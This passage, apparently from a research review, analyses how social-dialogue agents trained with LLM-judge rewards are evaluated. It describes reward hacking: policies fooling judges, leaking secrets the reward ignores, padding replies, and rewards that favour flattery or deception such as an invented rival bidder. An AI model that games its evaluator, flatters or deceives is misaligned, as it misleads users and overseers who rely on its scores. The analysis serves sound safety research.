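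The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.3 points either side of the estimate, from −1.2 to 1.4, so it includes both zero and the full gain of 0.60. If both models play the same characters in the same scenarios, the comparison becomes more precise, because some scenarios are hard for any model. With a correlation of 0.5 between matched conversations, the interval would still extend about 0.9 points either side. Without matching, the researchers would need roughly 270 conversations per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.60.

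The more favourable comparison is also uncertain. People scored the combined model 0.48 higher than SOTOPIA-π, about half the 0.97 difference in GPT-4o's scores, and an interval of 1.3 either side of 0.48 includes zero. Yu and colleagues conclude that their improvements generalise to human evaluation. People did rank the three models in the same order as GPT-4o, but random scores would produce that order one time in six.

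The human and GPT-4o scores may not cover the same conversations. GPT-4o's averages are identical to those for the full test on the hard scenarios, which has 140 conversations per model. If the 28 that people scored were unusually hard for the combined model, GPT-4o might also have given it a smaller lead on those. Reporting GPT-4o's averages for just the 28 would settle this without extra scoring.

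### Why a high correlation doesn't rule this out

GPT-4o's scores correlate most strongly with human scores, at 0.866, for the model in which people saw barely any gain. These results are compatible because a correlation calculated within one model's conversations doesn't show whether GPT-4o overrates that model as a whole. An invented example with four conversations per model illustrates this.

| Conversation | Model 1 (people, judge) | Model 2 (people, judge) |
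|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 4 | 3, 5 |
| Second | 5, 6 | 5, 7 |
| Third | 7, 8 | 7, 9 |
| Fourth | 8, 9 | 8, 10 |
| Mean | 5.75, 6.75 | 5.75, 7.75 |

The judge scores every conversation by the first model 1 point higher than people do, and every conversation by the second 2 points higher. The correlation between its scores and people's is therefore 1 within each model. But the judge puts the second model a point ahead, even though people rate the two equally.

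If *c* is the average amount by which the judge overrates a model, the gain it reports is

$$\text{judged gain}=\text{human gain}+(c_2-c_1)$$

For the goal-only and combined rewards, this gives 0.60 = 0.09 + 0.51. The correlations don't depend on either *c*, so they would be the same if the 0.51 were zero.

The 0.51 could be sampling error, or GPT-4o could really score the combined model more generously. The combined model's longer utterances may be the reason. If GPT-4o scores longer utterances slightly higher and people don't, every conversation by the combined model would get a similar bonus, which would raise its average but hardly affect the correlation.

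The rise in correlation from 0.674 to 0.866 is uncertain. With 28 conversations, the 95% intervals overlap, running from about 0.40 to 0.84 for the first correlation and from 0.73 to 0.94 for the second.

A better test would show people two conversations from the same scenario, one from each model, and ask which agent did better at its goal. The judge would answer the same question, and the researchers could compare how often people and the judge preferred the combined model. This would test the claim that matters for training, and people may find it easier to choose between two conversations than to decide whether one deserves a 6 or a 7.

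### SocialRL's audit

Wang and colleagues checked their judges on 100 conversations. Three annotators independently scored the outcome of each conversation and a total of 497 single turns. The researchers then compared the judges' scores with the annotators' average. The correlation was 0.816 for the process scores, 0.930 for the goal scores and 0.946 for the relationship scores.

These correlations are high, especially for the relationship score, where GPT-4 reached 0.56 in 2023. Better judge models may explain part of the difference, but SocialRL's relationship score is also narrower than SOTOPIA's. The goal judge follows a strict yes-or-no rule. If people also answer yes or no, and half the conversations succeed, a correlation of 0.93 means they agree with the judge on about 96 or 97 conversations in 100.

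High agreement is good evidence that a judge applies a rule as people would, but it doesn't show that the rule captures success. An annotator who follows the same rule will also give the untrained Ethan 0, while one who asks whether the group got its faster game might give 1.

The 0.816 for process scores covers six dimensions together, and Wang and colleagues give no separate figures for them. A single figure can hide one very bad dimension. If the six scores vary independently, by equal amounts and with equal weights, the correlation of their averages is the average of the six correlations:

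$$\frac{5\times0.95+0.15}{6}\approx0.82$$

The judge could be nearly perfect on five dimensions and close to useless on relational attunement, and the audit's overall figure would still be 0.82. The dimensions overlap, so the actual calculation is more complicated, but separate figures would show directly how well the judge does on each. It would also help to know whether the annotators could see the judge's criteria and verdicts. If they could, they may have been checking its reasoning instead of forming their own view, and people are often inclined to accept an answer that comes with a reason.

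The researchers also don't report how well the annotators agreed with one another. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the annotators' errors, the annotators must correlate with one another at about 0.74 or more for the judge to correlate at 0.946 with the average of three annotators. That would be high agreement for a dimension on which Zhou and colleagues' raters chose the same bin a third of the time. The annotators may have had clearer instructions, or the conversations may have ranged from obvious quarrels to obvious friendship.

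That range matters, because a correlation falls when the conversations become more alike, even if the judge is no less accurate. Suppose the true changes in the relationship have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the judge's errors one of 0.137. The correlation is

$$\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{0.4^2+0.137^2}}\approx0.946$$

Late in training, nearly every conversation might be pleasant and the standard deviation of the true changes shrink to 0.15. With the same errors, the correlation would be about 0.74. Wang and colleagues don't state whether their 100 conversations came from untrained models, fully trained ones or a mixture. Checking the judge matters most on the trained policy's conversations, because training has pushed that policy towards whatever the judge scores highly.

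The main results compare the models before and after training, but the paper doesn't report the same comparison using the annotators' scores from the audit. If the 100 audited conversations include some from both before and after training, the researchers could calculate it from ratings they already have.

### What an outside rater can't know

All of these raters read conversations they took no part in. Outside readers can reasonably check whether two people settled on a price, but they can judge less reliably how one person feels about the other. Benjamin might say "Totally fair. Give me, say, ninety seconds" because he is glad that somebody took charge, or because he is embarrassed and wants the subject closed. The transcript is the same in both cases, so the annotators and the judge could both be wrong even if they agree on a score of +0.6.

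When the partner is a language model, there may be no hidden feeling to misjudge. Benjamin is a character, so a reader's impression of how he feels is arguably all there is to measure. Problems arise when developers treat the score as evidence of how the agent would affect a real person.

From transcripts of video conversations alone, Lee and colleagues' small model accounted for only about 28% of the variation in how participants said they had felt. A stronger model later did much better, but feelings are probably still harder to read from a transcript than agreements are.

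Outside raters can also know too much. Zhou and colleagues' raters saw both characters' private goals, while each character knew only their own. A rater who knows that a seller is bluffing may give the relationship a lower score, even if the buyer noticed nothing and left satisfied. That score is too low for predicting whether the buyer will come back, but it is probably better than the buyer's own opinion for deciding whether the seller deserved the buyer's trust.

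On 20 hard tasks, Zhou and colleagues collected 40 conversations between a person and GPT-4 and 20 between two people. None of the people knew whether their partner was human. When people talked to GPT-4, both the GPT-4 judge and the human annotators rated the people as reaching their goals more fully. The gap was 1.10 points by GPT-4's scores (5.95 to 4.85) and 1.28 by human scores (6.53 to 5.25), so in this case the judge and the annotators agreed about a difference between players as well as about individual conversations. They agreed less about whether players kept secrets. In conversations between two people, GPT-4 found no leaks, while the annotators took off half a point on average.

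Those scores still came from GPT-4 and outside annotators, not from the people in the conversations. The only model tested was GPT-4 without any of this training. Yu and colleagues leave tests of their trained agents with human partners to future work. In such a test, researchers could ask each partner privately whether the agent had treated them fairly and whether they would deal with it again, then compare the answers with the judge's relationship score.

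The answers would also depend on who the partners are. "No deep dives" can be a joke in one circle of friends and a rebuke from somebody with no right to give one in another. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that social and cultural factors may bias GPT-4o's ratings, but correlating those ratings with the average human rating is a poor way to find such bias. Suppose half the raters think a blunt request improved the relationship by 2 points and half think it harmed it by 2 points. Their average is 0, so a judge that gives 0 matches the average exactly but disagrees with every rater. Separate correlations for each group of raters would expose this, but they would need many more people than the four in Yu and colleagues' checks or the three in SocialRL's.

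## How trained models exploit these rewards

Reward hacking happens when training raises the reward without a matching improvement in the behavior the designer wanted, or even makes that behavior worse. The model does not have to intend to cheat, because training makes high-scoring replies more frequent regardless of why they score well.

A model can fool the judge, as when Ethan talks vaguely about keeping the game moving and the judge credits him with a concrete proposal. It can neglect whatever the reward leaves out, for instance by giving away a secret when no dimension covers secrets. It can also meet a dimension's wording while defeating its purpose, as when Ethan raises the relationship score by praising Benjamin's slow play. A more accurate judge would notice that Ethan proposed nothing concrete, but it still wouldn't penalize him for giving away the secret, and it might still reward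 the praise if Benjamin liked it.

### Credit that better judges reject

The most detailed measurements of how models fool their judges come from medicine and science, not social tasks. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to answer questions, rewarding it for meeting the criteria on a checklist. One judge supplied the reward, either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers on the same criteria, but its grades did not affect the training.

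Every 25 training steps, the researchers picked out the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

$$E=\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

*N* is 1 for a newly credited criterion, *J* is 1 if the whole panel rejects it, and *w* is its weight. If the judge newly credits four equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects one of them, the rate is 25%.

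| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rises from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria when it graded the untrained model, but by the end of training the panel rejected most of GPT-4o-mini's new credits. An audit before training can therefore make a judge look much safer than it is.

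The rising rate alone doesn't prove that the model got better at fooling the judge, because the rate also rises when genuine improvements become rarer. Suppose 40 of 100 new credits are mistakes. If the judge keeps making 40 mistakes but genuine improvements fall from 60 to 20, the rate climbs to 67%. The rewards are better evidence, since GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with physician-written criteria, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then slipped to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper's text says a quarter). The model trained with the stronger judge finished at 0.316.

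Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. The judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole in 36% of cases, credited something the answer only implied in 35%, and accepted a related idea or the right general topic instead of the specific claim in 29%. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. A judge in a social task could easily make all three kinds of mistake. For example, it might credit Ethan with explaining the group's need and proposing a limit when he did only one, or treat "let's keep things moving" as a proposal. This is an inference, because nobody has measured an exploitation rate for SOTOPIA or SocialRL.

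### What stronger judges and early stopping achieve

Using a stronger judge worked best, lowering the exploitation rate a lot. The remaining 15% to 28% may overstate the problem, because some of the credits the panel rejected may be disagreements between equally good graders. On a 100-point measure of agreement with medical experts that weights passes and fails equally, the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2 and the three panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3.

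Increasing the policy's size from 7 billion parameters to 14 or 32 billion didn't help when it was trained with the weak judge. The medical exploitation rate still rose by about 25 percentage points at both larger sizes.

A cheaper remedy is to stop training before the damage grows. Mahmoud and colleagues look for the right moment without consulting any judge. They show the policy the checklist, let it write answers, and calculate how probable it would find those same answers without the checklist:

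$$\Delta=\text{average}\big[\log \pi(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})-\log \pi(\text{answer}\mid\text{question, checklist})\big]$$

The average is per token (a word or piece of a word). Δ is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the checklist what it would write with it. In all four main runs, Δ peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's reward, while the weak judge's reward didn't indicate when to stop training.

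The benefit was small, though. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping at the peak of Δ lost at most 0.13% of panel reward, while choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward lost 0.45% to 1.81%. The method also needs criteria that are set before the policy answers. A designer could show a policy SOTOPIA's fixed dimensions, but SocialRL's judge writes its criteria only after reading the reply.

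### Five judges and five partners

Yu and colleagues claim that their social training involved no reward hacking, which they define as a gain confined to one partner or one judge, or one that doesn't carry over to people. By that definition, their results with different judges are encouraging. The combined reward raised the goal score over imitation by 1.49 points with GPT-4 as the judge, 1.29 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.05 with GPT-4o, 0.92 with DeepSeek-V3 and 0.86 with Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-4o had labelled the training data, so a model that had merely learned GPT-4o's quirks should have gained most with GPT-4o as the judge, but that gain was only the third largest.

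Agreement among judges can't exclude an error that they all share. If *g* is the real gain, judge *j* reports

$$g_j=g+b+e_j$$

where *b* is the shared error and *e* is that judge's own. Averaging five judges reduces the individual errors but leaves *b* unchanged. All five might overrate long, fluent, friendly replies. They also apply the same SOTOPIA dimensions to transcripts that may not show whether a claim was true. The human ratings are the paper's only check on *b*, and the small gain they showed for the combined reward is a reason for doubt rather than proof of hacking. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* is more careful on this point: its three judges agree on which model reaches its goals best, and it states that this doesn't establish agreement with people.

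The results with different partners are less reassuring. The gain over imitation ranges from 1.48 points with GPT-4o as the partner to 0.17 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With Claude, the combined reward scores only slightly higher than the goal-only reward (6.71 to 6.61), and scores on the six dimensions other than the goal fell by a total of about 0.9 points compared with imitation.

The gain may be largest with GPT-4o because the reward model learned from conversations in which GPT-4o played both sides, and so learned which remarks work on GPT-4o. But the imitation-trained model did worst with GPT-4o, so it had the most room to improve there. Training with several kinds of partner would be a natural remedy, and testing with a kind left out of training would show whether it worked.

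Yu and colleagues also tested whether the training made the model less safe. Under ordinary instructions, the probability that it gave a toxic continuation to a provocative text fell from 0.78 to 0.50, and its accuracy on common-sense moral questions stayed at 0.86. These checks are useful, but they can miss deception, because an agent can politely invent a rival bidder and still answer moral questions correctly.

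### Secrets that the reward doesn't protect

The secret score is the clearest example of models neglecting a dimension that their reward doesn't score. The table shows the average secret score over all 90 scenarios after training with Yu and colleagues' different rewards, none of which covers secrets.

| Training reward | Secret score |
|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | −0.09 |
| Goal only | −0.06 |
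| Relationship only | −0.03 |
| Knowledge only | −0.03 |
| All three, equal weights | −0.61 |
| All three, relationship doubled | −0.74 |
| All three, knowledge doubled | −1.18 |
| All three, goal doubled | −1.31 |

The test has two pairs of characters per scenario, or about 180 conversations. An average of −0.61 therefore means about 110 points lost in total, which could come from eleven complete leaks or many partial ones. After training by imitation alone, the total lost was about 16 points.

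This number is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, because all four runs that combined the three dimensions leaked far more than any run with one dimension.

It is less clear why the combined reward causes leaks. The relationship-only reward did not cause them, which counts against the explanation that the model confides in others to win their affection and draw out information in return. A model that must pursue three aims at once may say more, and so have more chances to reveal a secret. The secret score on the hard scenarios was −0.01 when the same combined reward model only chose among the imitation-trained model's replies, compared with −0.26 after full training. The leaking evidently develops as the policy changes, so testing the reward model alone would have missed it.

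*Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* found the same weakness in an outside test of Yu and colleagues' published model, with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the judge and a different partner. The model scored −0.88 on secrets, the worst of eight methods. The next worst, an untrained 4-billion-parameter model, scored −0.44.

Neglect was greater in medicine, even with the stronger training judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with Mahmoud and colleagues' checklists, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the checklist weight rewarded things an answer should contain, and under 9% concerned errors or unwanted content.

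The comparison is somewhat tilted against the trained model. The judges without checklists were still told to score conciseness and pay special attention to false claims, and both criteria tend to count against long answers. A judge with different instructions might have scored the model higher. Still, the judges' preferences alone can't easily explain a drop of 0.85 in factual correctness.

### Scoring what was neglected

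The obvious remedy is to add the missing dimension to the reward. Yu and colleagues didn't add secret-keeping, but when they added believability, the secret score recovered to −0.08. Adding believability also lowered the goal score too much for this gain to be worthwhile, and the model may have kept its secrets only because it learned less overall.

Adding a secret score to the average might not be enough either, because gains on goal and relationship could still offset a leak. A gate on leaks would prevent this if the judge noticed them, but SOTOPIA's original judge often scored leaks more leniently than people did.

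For medicine, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest changing the weights, adding criteria against specific faults, and updating the checklists during training. They haven't tested these changes in their own runs. If the checklists are updated during training, a designer doesn't need to foresee every fault, but somebody still has to notice each new one.

### Does length buy a higher score?

None of the dimensions penalizes length. Training lengthened the utterances of Yu and colleagues' model from 37 words to 77 and its conversations from 14.4 turns to 19.6, close to SOTOPIA's usual limit of 20. As a result, the model's side of a conversation became about 2.8 times as long. The goal-only reward produced nearly as many turns (19.4) but shorter utterances, so the extra dimensions seem to lengthen utterances more than they add turns.

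Yu and colleagues present these figures as good news, reasonably worried that social training can also make models terse and repetitive. But longer utterances don't show that the conversation got better, because an utterance with room for an offer, a compliment and a question can score on goal, relationship and knowledge at once.

*Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* allows a partial test because it reports length and scores for several models with the same partner and judge. Its table covers SOTOPIA's 90 scenarios with five pairs of characters each and counts only the tested agent's tokens.

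| Model | Tokens per conversation | Goal | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 300 | 4.33 | −0.19 |
| The same model, told to be concise | 235 | 4.69 | −0.01 |
| TACT, trained to communicate efficiently | 281 | 5.61 | 0.82 |
| SFT+SDPO, trained on preferred stretches of dialogue | 436 | 5.28 | 1.49 |
| Yu and colleagues' published model | 1,104 | 4.79 | 0.98 |

The wordiest model used almost four times as many tokens as TACT but scored 0.82 lower on goal completion. On the hard scenarios, it had the lowest goal score of all eight methods, 3.00. However, it started from an older base model with a different tokenizer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length. The comparison also doesn't show what GPT-4o, the judge in the original experiments, would have preferred.

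The first two rows are a cleaner comparison because only the instruction differs, and in them brevity was associated with a higher goal score. On AgentSense, however, the same instruction lowered goal success from 48.4% to 45.2%, so the extra words may not always be padding.

Longer utterances may raise relationship scores. The two wordiest models in the table have the two highest relationship scores of all eight methods, on both the full set and the hard scenarios. Or these models may be friendlier, and friendliness may take more words. To test this, people could shorten the utterances without changing their content, and the judge could then score the conversations again.

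TACT discourages length during training. For each thing the agent says, a larger model proposes one shorter version and one version with a different strategy. A simulated partner answers each version, and the system measures how much more probable the agent's stated goal looks to the model after that exchange. Among eligible proposals, it picks the one with the highest gain per token:

$$k^*=\arg\max_k \frac{I_k}{C_k}$$

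*I* is the gain and *C* is the length, so a gain of 0.03 from 30 tokens beats a gain of 0.04 from 80. The student model then learns from the larger model's feedback on the student's own words, with the chosen proposal as a guide.

The result is good, but dividing by length may not have caused it. A version that ignored length when ranking the proposals used almost the same number of tokens (280) and reached a goal score of 5.09. The runs also differed in how much training data they included and how the researchers chose the final checkpoint. A model can also exploit a length penalty. The paper warns that a short commitment may look like progress towards the goal while leaving the agreement ambiguous.

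### Flattery and manipulation

A relationship reward can favour flattery even when the judge scores every reply correctly. Suppose a friend shows the agent a business plan with a serious flaw, and GRPO compares three replies that have these invented relationship scores.

| Reply | Relationship | Minus the group average |
|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw bluntly | 0 | −1.33 |
| Points it out tactfully | 1 | −0.33 |
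| Calls the plan brilliant | 3 | +1.67 |

The update makes praise more likely and both honest replies, including the tactful one, less likely. The judge may be right that the friend liked the praise best, but the friend's disappointment when the business fails comes after the episode and isn't scored.

A goal reward can similarly favour manipulation if sellers who invent a rival bidder close more deals than honest ones. As with the hidden car accident, a relationship score doesn't discourage the lie if the buyer never finds out.

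These examples show what the rewards would favour, not what the SOTOPIA-trained models have learned. Yu and colleagues' safety tests measure neither flattery nor deception in negotiation, and they acknowledge that current tests may miss manipulative behaviour in real use. Their relationship-only model scored 8.96 for believability, against 9.01 before training, although that dimension is supposed to penalise excessive politeness. Either the model didn't become a flatterer or GPT-4o didn't mark it down for flattery.

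The clearest evidence on warmth comes from outside SOTOPIA. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic*, trained five models to write warmer replies. The warmer models made more factual and medical errors than the originals and were more likely to endorse a user's false belief, particularly when the user expressed sadness. Because the models learned by imitating warm text rather than by maximising a relationship score, the study does not directly show that a relationship reward would have the same effect, though this is plausible.

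In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train models to win the approval of simulated users. Some models learned to manipulate or deceive, and could target the few users on whom this worked while behaving well with the rest. An average score over many partners could easily hide this behaviour. Because the reward was user approval, the study doesn't show how often a separate goal score would lead to the same behaviour.

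Mahmoud and colleagues' medical results show a milder case of a model satisfying the wording of its criteria but not their purpose. Some criteria asked for safety advice, such as telling the reader to see a doctor. After training, the model satisfied 60% of these by weight, up from 26%, but the judges without checklists rated its answers slightly less safe than before (5.61 against 5.76 out of 7). It was evidently easier for the model to add a disclaimer than to make its advice safer.

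To reduce this kind of hacking, Williams and colleagues used another language model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the policy learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed. A penalty for dishonesty likewise discourages only the lies that the judge can detect. Giving the judge the relevant facts, such as the car's accident history, would make it harder to fool, but designers can do that only for facts they wrote into the scenario.

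The system could also score the relationship after the truth comes out. Once the deal is done, it could tell the simulated buyer that there was no rival bidder and ask whether they would deal with the seller again. It could likewise tell a flattered friend about the flaw in the plan. The reward would then reflect some of the later consequences, although a simulated buyer may forgive more readily than a real one. Periodically giving real people the same information and asking them the same question would show how far to trust the simulation.
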